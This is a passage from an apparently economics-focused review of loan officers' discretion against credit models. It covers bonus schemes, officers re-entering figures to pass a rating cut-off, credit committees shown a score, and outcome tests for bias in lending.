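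A model that copied the managers perfectly would repeat their mistakes. In Liu's study, a model trained on repayment earned far more than models of the officers' decisions.

The few ratings that a model imitating the managers gets wrong may be the most valuable. A random forest that matches 95.9% of ratings gets about 1,500 wrong, more than four times the number of defaults in the data. It will probably miss changes based on information outside the file, so even with a high rate of agreement, the bank could lose important information by replacing its managers.

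A version of the regression test can separate what a model could learn from what it couldn't. Researchers first predict each officer's change from the recorded data, and call the prediction d₁ and the unexplained remainder d₂. They then fit

log odds of default = a + b × s + c₁ × d₁ + c₂ × d₂.

If only c₁ is positive, the officers' useful changes follow patterns in the file, and the lender can improve its model and do without the changes. If c₂ is positive, the officers know something that isn't in the file. Liu's measure of soft information, which works like d₂, weakly predicted profit. The model that predicts the changes must be fitted on different firms from those used to test them. Otherwise, a model that reproduced each firm's change would leave almost nothing in d₂, even if the officers had a great deal of private knowledge.

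Language models can add some of that private knowledge to the file. The Swiss banks did this crudely by asking officers to grade seven aspects of a firm as bad, average or good. A language model could read an officer's interview notes and record, for example, that the borrower expects a large contract to end in June. Researchers could add these facts to the score and see how much of c₂ remained.

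Notes on approved loans, like those at the Zhejiang lender, tend to be favourable, so it would be better to collect notes on every applicant before the decision. The test loans should also date from after the language model's training, since a model trained on reports of a firm's later bankruptcy could appear to find warnings in an innocuous note. If the facts in the notes did predict default, the lender might no longer need officers to adjust the score, but it would still need someone to talk to borrowers.

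## Paying loan officers by volume or by repayment

In 2005, a large US bank began paying some of its small-business loan officers a lower salary plus a bonus based mainly on how much they lent. Agarwal and Ben-David (2018), in *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information*, report that these officers made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and the default rate was 24% higher, although the borrowers looked no riskier on paper. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, tested several pay schemes on loan officers in India. Those who earned a bonus when a borrower repaid and lost money when one defaulted made more profitable loans.

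Both studies are relevant because pay affects how loan officers use their discretion, including what they do with soft information, but neither study compares officers with a credit model.

### The American bank's bonus scheme

The bank was one of the five largest in the country, and the pilot took place in its New England division. An officer there checked an applicant's documents, looked up credit scores for the business and its owner, interviewed the applicant and gave a risk rating from 1 (safest) to 10. A computer system suggested broad terms, and the officer had to justify any departure from the bank's usual practice. The officer and the branch manager then made the decision together.

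From January 2005, about half of the officers received 80% of their old salary plus a bonus. The amount lent counted for 50% of the bonus formula, and the number of loans and the speed of decisions counted for 25% each, so repayment had no weight. The main safeguard was a review of approved loans, which disqualified officers from the scheme if more than 5% of their approvals had unsatisfactory underwriting. Management hoped the bonus would make officers seek out new customers.

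Past mergers had left the bank with two payroll systems, and it ran the pilot on one of them rather than choosing officers at random. Officers could not switch systems, and Agarwal and Ben-David find no significant differences between the two groups' applications or loans in 2004, before the bonus began. They compare how each group changed between the two years, using 30,268 applications.

| | Salaried group, 2004 | Salaried group, 2005 | Bonus group, 2004 (before the bonus) | Bonus group, 2005 |
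|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 6,920 | 7,564 | 7,996 | 7,788 |
| Share approved | 44.9% | 51.2% | 43.6% | 59.2% |
| Loans made | 2,192 | 2,744 | 2,548 | 3,680 |
| Average loan | $224,614 | $253,219 | $216,048 | $301,004 |
| Loans larger than the borrower requested | 3.5% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 17.4% |
| Default within 12 months | 4.2% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 5.2% |

The reported 31% increase in loans is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to an increase of about 36%. The totals in the table suggest a smaller relative increase of about 15%, since loans grew by 44% in the bonus group and 25% in the salaried group. The regression averages proportional changes across officers and months, so its estimate need not match the totals, but the gap makes the size of the effect uncertain. The 24% rise in defaults is based on default rates of 5.2% and 4.2%. Adjusting for the officer, industry and month makes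 the difference 1.2 percentage points, or 28%.

The extra loans came from approving more applications, not from attracting new customers. The bonus group handled slightly fewer applications in 2005 than in 2004 but approved many more of them. According to the published abstract, the officers attracted new applications, but in the July 2017 version, which has the same abstract, Agarwal and Ben-David found no significant increase in the number or quality of applications. In a September 2015 draft, they gave the increase in approvals as 28% and put more emphasis on officers persuading existing applicants to borrow larger amounts.

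### How officers came to ignore bad news

Agarwal and Ben-David infer the loss of soft information by elimination. The officers on bonuses received the same kinds of application as before but approved more of them. The approved applicants had similar credit scores, interest rates and predicted risk of default, yet more of them defaulted. The explanation must therefore be something the file didn't record, such as what the officer learned in the interview.

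Suppose a loan officer interviews 100 applicants with identical files. The officer feels reassured about 70 of them, of whom 4% will default, and has doubts about the other 30, of whom 8% will default. An officer on a salary refuses the 30, and 4% of the loans default. An officer who earns a bonus for each loan approves all 100, and 5.2% default. The average credit score is the same in both cases because the files are identical.

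The approval decisions provide some direct support. For officers paid bonuses, the effect of outside credit scores on approval nearly doubled, and the effect of the officer's own risk rating fell by two thirds. But in the fullest version of this test, only the change in the effect of the business's credit score is statistically significant.

A branch manager who hadn't interviewed the applicant depended on the officer's account, and the officer now had a reason to leave out bad news. The manager, whose pay had not changed, was therefore poorly placed to stop the weaker loans. Heider and Inderst (2012), in *Loan Prospecting*, model a bank that has to pay officers both to find borrowers and to report truthfully on them. When competition makes finding borrowers more important, the bank may disregard soft information and rely on hard information alone. It would then ignore good news as well as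 bad, and some applicants with weak files would lose the benefit of an officer's recommendation. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers in the pilot, by contrast, overlooked mainly unfavourable information.

The larger loans may also explain some of the defaults. The researchers predicted default from the amount requested, not the amount approved, so their prediction couldn't reflect the added risk when someone who had asked for $250,000 received $300,000. The 2015 draft attributed about half of the increase in defaults to loans larger than the borrower had requested. If that is right, ignored soft information explains at most the other half.

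The bonus for speed also makes the results harder to interpret. Decisions took about three days less than the usual 40 or so. Some officers may have approved applicants they knew were doubtful, while others may have asked fewer questions.

### Why the default model lost its predictive power

Agarwal and Ben-David built a default model from the bank's 2004 loans, using credit scores, collateral and the requested amount, and then tested it on the 2005 loans. It predicted defaults among the salaried officers' loans but had no detectable relationship with defaults among the bonus officers' loans.

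The officers probably did not cause this by altering the model's inputs, since an outside agency supplied the credit scores and the officers had little control over collateral valuations. Agarwal and Ben-David suggest two other causes, the unusual loan sizes and the loss of soft information.

A model fitted to loans of ordinary size can't be relied on for much larger ones. If risk rises slowly up to a certain level of debt and steeply beyond it, records from below that level won't show the steep rise. In the pilot, the model failed on bonus officers' loans that were larger than the borrower had requested, but its performance was not significantly worse on their other loans. This fits the explanation, although the estimates are too imprecise to show that the model did worse on the first group than on the second.

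Losing soft information can weaken a model even if loan sizes stay the same. For example, bonus officers might approve applicants with strong files despite bad interviews, because those loans are easy to defend, but still refuse applicants with both a weak file and a bad interview.

| Borrowers | Salaried officers | Bonus officers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong file, good interview | 100 loans, 2 defaults | 100 loans, 2 defaults |
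| Strong file, bad interview | No loans | 50 loans, 6 defaults |
| Weak file, good interview | 100 loans, 6 defaults | 100 loans, 6 defaults |
| Default rate for strong files | 2% | 5.3% |
| Default rate for weak files | 6% | 6% |

A model built from the salaried officers' loans predicts that weak files are three times as risky as strong ones, but among the bonus officers' loans the two are almost equally risky. The model was accurate only because officers had screened out the bad risks among applicants with strong files, and its data would not show that they had stopped.

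If officers still recognised risky borrowers but lent to them anyway, their own risk ratings should have become better at predicting default. Two regressions give contradictory evidence. In one, the ratings predicted default more strongly for the bonus officers' loans than for other loans. In the other, which adjusts for the interest rate and the model's prediction, the ratings did not predict default among the bonus officers' loans at all. The bonus officers' 2005 loans included only 192 defaults, so tests that use several overlapping measures of risk can easily give unstable results.

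A lender that changes its officers' pay should therefore test its model again, even if the model and the applicants have not changed. The American bank noticed the problem because its risk managers checked the pilot every month. Early in 2006, they reported that defaults were higher than expected, and management returned everyone to a fixed salary with no bonus.

### An experiment with files whose outcomes were known

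Cole and colleagues could vary pay more cleanly because their officers were not making real loans. They recruited just over 200 loan officers from Indian banks, who typically had about ten years' experience, and asked them to judge old applications in a computer laboratory. The officers made 14,675 decisions.

The 676 files came from a large Indian lender and concerned unsecured loans of about $3,000 to $10,000 to small businesses that were new customers. For the loans it had made, the lender supplied at least nine months of repayment records, which is long enough to capture most defaults, since more than 90% of defaults on these loans occur in the first five months. The researchers counted a loan as bad if the borrower had missed at least two payments and was still at least 60 days late.

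They also included some applications that the lender had refused, so nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid. In each session, an officer judged six files: four from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted and one the lender had refused. The researchers seem to have treated a refused application as a default when calculating officers' pay, because they describe a session in which an officer approves "two bad loans". They left refused applications out of their profit figures.

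The officers saw each business's accounts, reports of visits to its premises and, for most applicants, a credit report. They could not meet or telephone anyone, so the experiment tests how pay affects officers' use of hard information when they have no model to override.

The researchers randomly assigned each session one of these three main schemes. Amounts are in rupees per application, and 50 rupees were worth about $1.

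| Pay scheme | Approve, borrower repays | Approve, borrower defaults | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Weak repayment bonus | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Strong bonus with penalty | 50 | −100 | 0 |

In some sessions, officers had to wait three months for their pay. In others, they received 200 rupees at the start, which they could lose through bad decisions.

### When an officer gains from a loan that loses money

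These schemes give officers different incentives to approve the same marginal loan. A bank that gains 1,200 on a repaid loan and loses 4,800 on a default breaks even at a default risk of 20%. The table shows this bank's expected profit and how much more an officer expects to earn by approving the loan than by refusing it.

| Default risk | Bank's expected profit | Volume bonus | Weak repayment bonus | Strong bonus with penalty |
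|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | +300 | +20 | +7 | +27.5 |
| 25% | −300 | +20 | +5 | +12.5 |
| 40% | −1,200 | +20 | +2 | −10 |
| 60% | −2,400 | +20 | −2 | −40 |

At a 25% risk of default, all three officers gain by approving a loan that loses the bank money. At 40%, the officer who faces a penalty refuses and the others still approve. At 60%, only the officer on a volume bonus approves, and would do so even if default were certain.

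Linking pay to repayment therefore isn't enough to align the officer's interests with the bank's. If an officer earns r for a repaid loan, loses d for a default and gets nothing for refusing, approving pays whenever the default risk is below

r / (r + d).

This has the same form as the bank's break-even rate, g / (g + L), and the two are equal when d / r = L / g. This bank loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan, so a bonus of 50 should come with a penalty of 200, not 100. A penalty of 450 would be too harsh, because the officer would refuse any loan with a default risk above 10%, including many that would make money.

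The schemes also differ in how much they reward careful reading. If one loan in five will default, reading enough to identify every bad loan adds nothing to an officer's pay under the volume bonus. Compared with approving everything, it raises average pay per application from 16 rupees to 18 under the weak repayment bonus and from 20 to 40 under the strong one. In about half of the sessions, officers had to pay 3 rupees for each section of the file beyond the basic details. An officer who cared only about money would pay for information under the strong bonus but not under the other two schemes.

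### What the officers did

| | Weak repayment bonus | Strong bonus with penalty | Volume bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications approved | 72% | 69% | 84% |
| Good loans approved | 78% | 75% | 87% |
| Bad loans refused | 28% | 39% | 19% |
| Profit per approved loan | $693 | $801 | $648 |
| Profit per application | $530 | $576 | $555 |

The strong bonus made officers work harder. After adjustments, they read about 0.4 more sections per file, compared with an average of five, and they spent more when they had to pay for information. The loans they approved earned $149 to $176 more each than those approved by officers on the weak bonus, depending on the adjustments, and the higher estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. The gain per application was $85 to $115, which is not significant at that level. These gains are large compared with a bonus of about a dollar, so a bank could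 pay a much larger bonus and still gain more than it spent.

Officers on the volume bonus approved more loans, both good and bad. They did not read significantly less than officers on the weak bonus, and they refused 16% of applications even though each refusal cost them 20 rupees. Cole and colleagues suggest that officers cared about their reputations and careers. Consistent with this, younger officers and those from private banks, where promotion may depend more on performance, put in more effort.

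The effect of volume pay on profit is less clear. In the full sample, it had no detectable effect on profit per approved loan, but in the sessions where information cost money, it lowered this profit by a statistically significant $166. Profit per application was slightly higher than under the weak bonus, because most applicants were good and approving more of them brought in more interest. But this figure leaves out applications the original lender had refused. Officers on the volume bonus approved 71% of those, compared with 49% under the weak bonus. If many of those applicants would have defaulted, volume pay did more damage than the profit figures show.

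Officers on the volume bonus may also have judged borrowers to be safer. Their risk ratings were about 0.15 standard deviations better, but the difference disappears when Cole and colleagues compare ratings of the same file and adjust for differences between officers. Similarly, in the American bank's unadjusted figures, the bonus officers' 2005 loans had a better average risk rating than the salaried group's (4.93 against 5.44) but defaulted more often. The adjusted figures for approved applications show no significant difference in ratings. If volume pay does inflate ratings, a bank that monitors officers using their own ratings may see an improvement while its loans get worse.

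### Delayed pay and penalties that officers can't afford

A bank can't reward repayment until it knows whether the borrower has repaid. In the experiment, a three-month delay eliminated the extra effort that the strong bonus produced. Suppose reading another section costs an officer 3 rupees today and raises the expected bonus by 5. Reading is worthwhile if the bonus arrives at once, but not if the officer values money in three months at half its present worth. Real loans take longer to default, and officers may expect to have left the bank by then.

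Delaying a volume bonus may make it less harmful, because a distant bonus is less tempting. Profit per approved loan was $166 lower than under the weak bonus when officers received the volume bonus immediately, and $55 lower, which was not statistically significant, when they had to wait. The difference between the two estimates is only marginally significant.

Penalties are also weak because a bank usually can't make an officer repay more than the officer has earned. An officer with no other bonus to lose would get 50 rupees if the next borrower repaid and nothing if the borrower defaulted, so the officer would gain by approving almost anyone. Some officers received 200 rupees in advance, which gave them something to lose. They read slightly more and approved slightly fewer loans than others under the same penalty, but neither difference was statistically significant, and profit hardly changed.

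Effort also depended on more than pay. Officers a quarter of the way from the top of the range for effort read about 45% more sections than those a quarter of the way from the bottom, a larger difference than any pay scheme produced.

### Judging discretion separately from pay

After the American bank changed how it paid its officers, they had as much discretion as before, but many more of their loans defaulted. Any comparison of officers with a model therefore tests officers under a particular pay scheme. The car lender whose automated system outperformed its underwriters paid them per contract, plus a quarterly performance payment. Salaried underwriters might have done better, so that experiment can't show how much of the gap came from poor judgment.

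The American pilot also provides evidence about applicants whom officers would normally refuse. Researchers usually can't tell whether such refusals were wise, because they never see how the refused applicants would have repaid (the selective labels problem). In the pilot, the bonus led officers to approve more applicants from a similar pool, and the bank could see how they repaid. For every 100 loans that salaried officers would have made, with 4.2 defaults, the bonus officers made 131, with 6.8 defaults. The 31 additional loans therefore account for 2.6 defaults, a rate of about 8%, or twice the usual rate. If larger loans caused half of the increase in the default rate, the rate for the additional loans is still about 6%.

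The applicants' files did not predict this difference, so the salaried officers had probably been refusing people who were riskier than they looked. This suggests that their soft information was useful. Whether those refusals also raised profit depends on the break-even default rate. On the terms used above, that rate is 20%, so loans with a default rate of 8% would be well worth making. But Agarwal and Ben-David count only defaults in the first year of five-year loans, and they do not measure profit.

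The Indian experiment shows that pay can also improve officers' judgment, at least when they work from a file and are paid quickly. A lender whose officers can override a model could pay for volume only on loans the model also recommends, and tie the reward to repayment when officers approve someone the model refused. Officers would then have a reason to look for good borrowers among the people the model refused, but couldn't earn a bonus merely by approving them. The Zhejiang lender took a simpler step in July 2024, when it began to evaluate officers on defaults as well as approvals.

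## How a score changes officers' effort and the data they enter

A lender that distrusts its officers' judgement can forbid overrides. A large European bank did this for consumer loans, but its officers still entered the figures that the credit model used. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, found that when an application failed, officers often changed the figures and tried again. At the cut-off, loans that took three or more attempts defaulted more often than others with the same final rating.

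A score can also make officers work better. Paravisini and Schoar (2015) report in *The Incentive Effect of Scores* that credit committees at a Colombian bank spent longer on applications and reached decisions on more of them when they could see a score. Most of the increase in decisions appeared even when the committee only knew that it would see a score later.

### Trying again after a rejection

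Berg and colleagues studied 242,011 applications that 5,634 officers handled between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank's model combined an outside credit score, personal details such as age, the applicant's history with the bank, and a financial score based on income, costs, assets and liabilities. It rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), and the system automatically rejected anyone rated worse than the cut-off.

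After a rejection, the officer could drop the application or change an entry and ask for a new rating. The bank's official records kept only the last attempt. One risk-management system stored every attempt, but officers generally didn't know this, and the bank's risk managers had rarely used it. The risk managers did check a random sample of the paperwork, such as salary certificates, after the loans had been made.

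The officers' bonus, worth up to 25% of salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on defaults. The average fee for a completed loan was about 20 times the extra fee for improving a rating by one notch, so officers gained far more from getting an applicant past the cut-off than from improving a rating that already passed.

This is how one officer handled an application for €4,000 on 4 May 2009, when the worst acceptable rating was 11.

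| Time | Liabilities (€) | Monthly income (€) | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03 pm | 23,000 | 1,900 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:14 pm | 23,000 | 1,950 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:15 pm | 10,000 | 1,950 | 11 | Officer rejects |
| 4:15 pm | 19,000 | 1,950 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:16 pm | 10,000 | 1,950 | 11 | Officer accepts |

It is hard to think of a good reason for the officer to change the liabilities from 10,000 to 19,000 and back in less than two minutes, though a single correction might have been justified.

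Officers made an average of 1.83 attempts per application. According to the published counts, about 35,400 applications failed on the first attempt, and about 5,600 of those (16%) had a passing rating on the last attempt.

### What happened when the cut-off moved

Many repeated entries could still be honest corrections, since weak applicants may have more complicated finances, which would lead to more mistakes. Berg and colleagues could test this because the bank, worried about the economy, tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 on 1 January 2009 but left the officers' lending targets unchanged. An applicant with a first rating of 12 would have passed in December and failed in January.

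| First rating | Average attempts, May–December 2008 | Average attempts, January 2009–June 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |
| 16 | 2.96 | 2.64 |

In both periods, the number of attempts jumps at the first failing rating. Applicants with a rating of 15 failed under both rules, but they were one notch short of passing under the first and four notches short under the second, and officers made fewer attempts for them after the change. Attempts would not follow the cut-off in this way if officers were only correcting honest mistakes.

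### Which figures changed

The changes affected the part of the rating that officers could most easily influence. Between the first and last attempts, the average ratio of assets to liabilities rose from 41% to 58% among applications that failed at first, but only from 185% to 193% among those that passed. The outside credit score and the scores based on the customer's history with the bank hardly changed.

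An officer needs documents to add income or assets, but can reduce liabilities or costs by leaving something out. Of these changes, only reductions in liabilities and costs predicted default. Loans also defaulted more often when the officer had made the attempts in quick succession, which leaves little time to check anything with the customer.

The next table compares loans with the same final rating. It shows the share that defaulted within 12 months.

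| Final rating | One or two attempts | Three or more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2008: 12 | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| 2008: 14 (worst passing rating) | 7.1% | 12.1% |
| 2009–10: 9 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 2009–10: 11 (worst passing rating) | 7.8% | 10.1% |

The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level only for the worst passing rating, where an officer could have turned a failure into a pass. It probably understates the damage, because the first column includes applications that failed once and passed at the second attempt, and because an officer who knows the model well may enter a passing figure the first time. Consistent with the second reason, loans from officers who had recently used the system heavily defaulted more often than others with the same number of attempts.

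### Overrides that leave no record

An officer who understates an applicant's debts to get past the cut-off has in effect overridden the model to approve the loan. This could improve the decision if the officer knows that the customer is reliable and believes that only false data will correct the model's mistake. If officers were correcting mistakes in this way, these borrowers should have defaulted less often than their first ratings implied. Berg and colleagues found that the first rating predicted default and the change in rating did not, so by the test used for openly adjusted scores, the officers' changes contained no useful information.

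A rough calculation from their figures supports this. In 2008, when applicants with ratings of 12 to 14 could still get loans without manipulation, between 5% and 8% of those who needed only one or two attempts defaulted. Default rates at ratings 9 and 10 later rose by about 40%, and a similar rise would put the rate for ratings of 12 to 14 between 7% and 11% from 2009 on. Loans that reached an 11 after three or more attempts had a default rate of 10.1%, which is within the range expected if their true ratings were 12 to 14.

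A higher default rate doesn't prove that these loans lost money. But in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, the published version of the study, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimate that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. They also find that officers with poor sales manipulated more towards the end of the year.

The ban on overrides therefore led officers to use their discretion when entering data instead of when making the decision, much as the car lender's 125% limit led underwriters to favour loans just below it. Discretion is harder to supervise in this form. A lender can count open overrides, ask officers for their reasons and track the defaults. But this bank's official records left out the earlier attempts, so an applicant whose figures an officer had altered looked like any other who had passed.

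False entries can also make the next model less accurate. If officers record many borrowers who owe €23,000 as owing €10,000, a model trained on those records will overestimate the risk of lending to people with modest debts. Applicants who really owe €10,000 would then get worse ratings.

A lender could catch much of this by flagging applications whose liabilities fall sharply just after a rejection. Berg and colleagues advise banks to either remove the skewed incentives or reliably detect false entries.

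### When a second person must approve the rating

Another common safeguard is to have someone else approve the officer's work. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, studied 10,568 ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. Loan officers graded each firm and could override its rating, as at the nine Swiss banks described earlier. Of the ratings, 77% needed a credit officer's approval. Loan officers' pay depended directly or indirectly on lending volume, while credit officers' pay did not.

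Loan officers proposed higher ratings when they needed a credit officer's approval. Credit officers expected this and reversed part of the inflation. More experienced loan officers then inflated the parts of the rating that credit officers were least likely to correct. Overall, the approval requirement did not make the ratings more informative.

Three of the banks required approval for more than 90% of ratings, and two required it for almost none. Only one had a substantial share of ratings that needed approval and of ratings that didn't, so the evidence must come either from that bank or from comparing banks that may differ in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer who sees only the officer's file is a weak substitute for better incentives.

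### A score for Colombian credit committees

In Paravisini and Schoar's experiment, officers kept their discretion and received a score to help them use it. BancaMia, the Colombian bank, makes unsecured loans averaging less than $1,300 to very small businesses without audited accounts. A loan officer visits the business and might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunchtime. The application then goes to a committee of that officer, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists.

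Committees rarely refused anyone, because officers had already turned away weak applicants or steered them towards smaller loans. They mainly set the amount and length of each loan. If they couldn't agree, they could refer the application to a regional manager or send the officer to collect more information. Both were expensive for the bank, since a regional manager's basic pay was at least four times a loan officer's. But members' bonuses depended on the number, size and repayment of the branch's loans, no matter who made the decision, so members lost little by referring difficult cases to the manager.

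The bank had commissioned a score that predicted default from the information officers already collected, including their impressions of how well the owner knew the business. For four months in eight branches, a research assistant sat with the committee and randomly assigned each application to one of three groups as the discussion began:

- For 335 applications, the committee saw no score.
- For 563, it saw the score before discussing the application.
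- For 523, it made a provisional decision, saw the score and then made a final decision.

The table shows the average effect of the score, with the last two groups combined. Asterisks mark estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | Without a score | Effect of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Committee reached no decision | 11.0% | −4.6 points |
| Referred to the regional manager | 4.8% | −2.3 points |
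| Sent back for more information | 6.3% | −1.7 points* |
| Time spent on the application | 4.7 minutes | +0.76 minutes |

The score roughly halved referrals to managers, and committee discussions became 16% longer. The increase came mainly from applications that took a long time anyway, which suggests that committees were working through difficult cases they would otherwise have referred.

### Deciding before the score appears

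The third group separates two ways a score could have this effect. The score might give the committee useful information, or it might make members apply their existing knowledge more carefully because it will soon show whether their view was reasonable. If only the information mattered, the committee would have no reason to put effort into a provisional decision, because it could wait for the score and then change its mind.

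Committees became more decisive before they saw the score. The share of applications they settled was 3.9 percentage points higher than in the group without scores at the provisional stage, and 5.2 points higher after they had seen the score. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that 75% of the improvement came from expecting a score. The provisional and final decisions were the same in 515 of the 523 cases. In seven of the other eight, the committee had planned to refer the application but approved it after seeing the score.

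The score was not tied to anyone's pay, and nobody outside the committee saw the provisional decision, so any pressure must have come from within the committee. *The Incentive Effect of IT* (Paravisini and Schoar 2013), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that members may not want to pass a case to the boss once the score shows it was easy. A score might also reassure members who fear being blamed if a loan goes bad.

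The 75% figure is less reliable than it looks because the remaining 25% represents only six applications. Seeing the score increased the number settled from 491 to 497. Members could also change a provisional decision freely, which might have made them more willing to commit. A fourth group that made provisional decisions but never saw a score would have shown whether this mattered.

By the third month, committees were settling as many applications in the group without scores as they did with a score. Paravisini and Schoar think members had learned to predict the score from the file. But if committees had worked harder mainly because they might be checked, they had no such reason to do so when no score was coming, unless members who could guess the score had begun to check one another.

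### Whether the Colombian loans got better

The randomised comparison shows no significant effect of the score on the number of loans, their size or their repayment. The default rate after a year was 1.6 percentage points lower with a score, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5.5 points to a rise of about 2.3. The committees' learning would also have made any benefit look smaller.

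Paravisini and Schoar therefore compared the eight branches with eight similar ones that had no scores. Relative to those branches, the share of loans that defaulted fell by 1.2 points during the experiment, and the return on lending rose by 1.5 points. Both estimates are significant only at the 10% level, and 16 branches are too few for much confidence in the margins of error. The amount of lending did not change, so the more certain benefit is that the bank made about the same loans with less of its managers' time.

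Officers at BancaMia could have manipulated the score because it relied on their own impressions. The researchers found no significant change during the experiment in how well the score predicted default. Unlike the European officers, BancaMia's officers had no cut-off to meet, and they earned more when borrowers repaid. They also collected the information before anyone knew whether the committee would see a score.

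### Credit bureau data in place of a site visit

A lender can prevent officers from manipulating a score by basing it on data they don't enter. *Credit Scoring vs. Expert Judgment* (Gietzen 2017) reports an experiment with such a score at a small-business lender in Africa. Officers normally visited each business, drew up basic accounts with the owner and took the application to a committee. From May to August 2015, a randomly chosen half of the lender's 28 branches used a score based entirely on records from a credit bureau, which collects borrowers' loan histories from many lenders.

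The system gave a green light for approval, a red light for refusal and an orange light for applications that needed the usual assessment. Staff could override the system with management's permission. The other branches carried on as before, although their officers could read the credit bureau's report on each applicant.

The branches with scores refused 6 percentage points more applications. Their borrowers were also 3.2 points more likely to fall over 30 days behind at some point, but this difference was not statistically significant. Gietzen concludes that a much simpler procedure produced loans of similar quality. With so few branches, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points fewer late borrowers to 9 points more, so the experiment doesn't show that the score was as good as the officers.

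The score also did not fully replace the officers. About a fifth of applications got an orange light, and staff followed only 37% of the red lights. Some overrides corrected the credit bureau's mistakes, such as a loan that the borrower had already repaid. Others reflected distrust of the computer or officers' concern about their lending volume, because their pay depended on both volume and repayment.

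The other branches provide unusually good evidence on whether red lights were worth following. Gietzen calculated what the system would have recommended there, but the officers never saw it and lent to 89% of the applicants who would have had a red light. Of these borrowers, 27.3% were late, compared with 21.6% of all borrowers in those branches. The selective labels problem is limited because only 11% of red-light applicants did not get loans. The late rate for the whole red-light group would have been 24% if none of that 11% had been late and 36% if all of them had.

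The red light therefore identified riskier people, but most of them would have paid without a long delay. If officers could tell who those people were, they would have improved on the system by lending only to them, but there is little sign that they did. In the branches with scores, officers refused many more red-light applicants than before, yet 27.1% of those who still got loans were late, almost the same share as in the other branches. Red-light borrowers in the branches with scores were 5.4 percentage points more likely to be late than green-light borrowers, compared with 6.9 points before the experiment, when officers there couldn't see the lights.

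The lender might still have profited from these overrides, even though 27% of the borrowers were late, because they paid more than 60% a year in interest and a late payment is not necessarily a default.

Gietzen estimates that the system as a whole raised the lender's profit on most loans by saving on screening costs. If the lender normally earns 7% on its loans, his assumptions imply that it saves about $15.50 on a $600 loan, spends $2.30 on the score and loses $2.50 in profit from additional refusals, for a net gain of $10.70. But he assumes the 10% fall in screening costs rather than measuring it, and he notes that officers often processed green-light applications no faster than before. He also assumes that the score had no effect on repayment. If the 3.2-point increase in late borrowers was real and each additional late borrower cost the lender half of the loan, the gain would shrink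 to less than $2.

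## Unequal treatment of borrowers by officers and by the targets set for them

Loan officers with discretion can treat some groups of borrowers worse than others, even when this costs the lender money. At a high-cost lender in the UK, marginal loans to immigrants earned about £570 more than marginal loans to native-born applicants. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) attributes the gap to the lender's bonus scheme, which penalised staff for early defaults even though most of the profit depended on what borrowers did later.

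In US mortgage lending, staff can override an automated recommendation that ignores race. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) found that lenders refused Black applicants 2 percentage points more often than white applicants with the same recommendation and similar recorded finances. A model can also reproduce past bias, but there is little evidence that officers' overrides correct it.

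### Why the outcome test needs marginal loans

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which uses the results of decisions to check for bias. If officers hold two groups to the same standard, their marginal loans to each group, the ones they only just approve, should be equally profitable. If marginal loans to one group earn more, officers have been refusing applicants from that group who would have been more profitable than some they accepted from the other.

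Comparing average profits across groups of borrowers can give the wrong answer about whether officers treat them equally. If a lender gains 1,200 on a repaid loan and loses 4,800 on a default, as in the earlier example, its expected profit is 900 on a loan with a 5% risk of default, 600 at 10% and 60 at 19%. Officers in this example lend to borrowers from groups A and B with a default risk of up to 19%, but to borrowers from group C only up to 10%.

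| Group | Loans at 5% risk | Riskiest loans accepted | Average profit | Profit on marginal loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 at 19% | 732 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 80 at 19% | 228 | 60 |
| C | 44 | 56 at 10% | 732 | 600 |

Officers hold groups A and B to the same standard, although the averages suggest that they demand more of A. They refuse applicants from group C who are safer than some of the people they accept from A, even though the averages suggest that they treat these two groups equally. Only the last column is correct for both comparisons.

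### Comparing strict and lenient examiners

The UK lender made loans of £200 to £2,000, usually for less than six months, at interest rates averaging about 600% a year. Dobbie and colleagues studied 45,507 first-time applications that 254 loan examiners handled in its branches between 2012 and 2014. The lender set a minimum credit score, and examiners could accept or refuse anyone above it after a short interview. They did not decide the amount, price or length of the loan.

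Each branch assigned applicants to examiners by blind rotation. Native-born applicants could get any examiner on duty, while immigrants got one who shared their ethnic background. Within each pool, strict and lenient examiners saw similar applicants, so the researchers could isolate the marginal loans.

For example, suppose a strict examiner and a lenient one each see 100 applicants. The strict examiner lends to 60 people, who earn the lender £15,000 in total, and the lenient one lends to 70, who earn it £18,300. The ten additional loans earn £3,300, or £330 each. This comparison avoids the selective labels problem because the lenient examiner's records show how loans that the strict examiner would have refused turned out. But it assumes that the lenient examiner would accept everyone the strict one would. If the two preferred different applicants, the difference in profit could not be attributed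 to any identifiable group of marginal borrowers.

The researchers measure profit as everything a borrower paid the lender over the whole relationship, minus everything the lender paid out.

| Groups compared | Profit on marginal loans | Gap on marginal loans | Gap in average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant and native-born | £767 and £197 | £570 | £102 |
| Older and younger | £688 and £340 | £348 | £88 |

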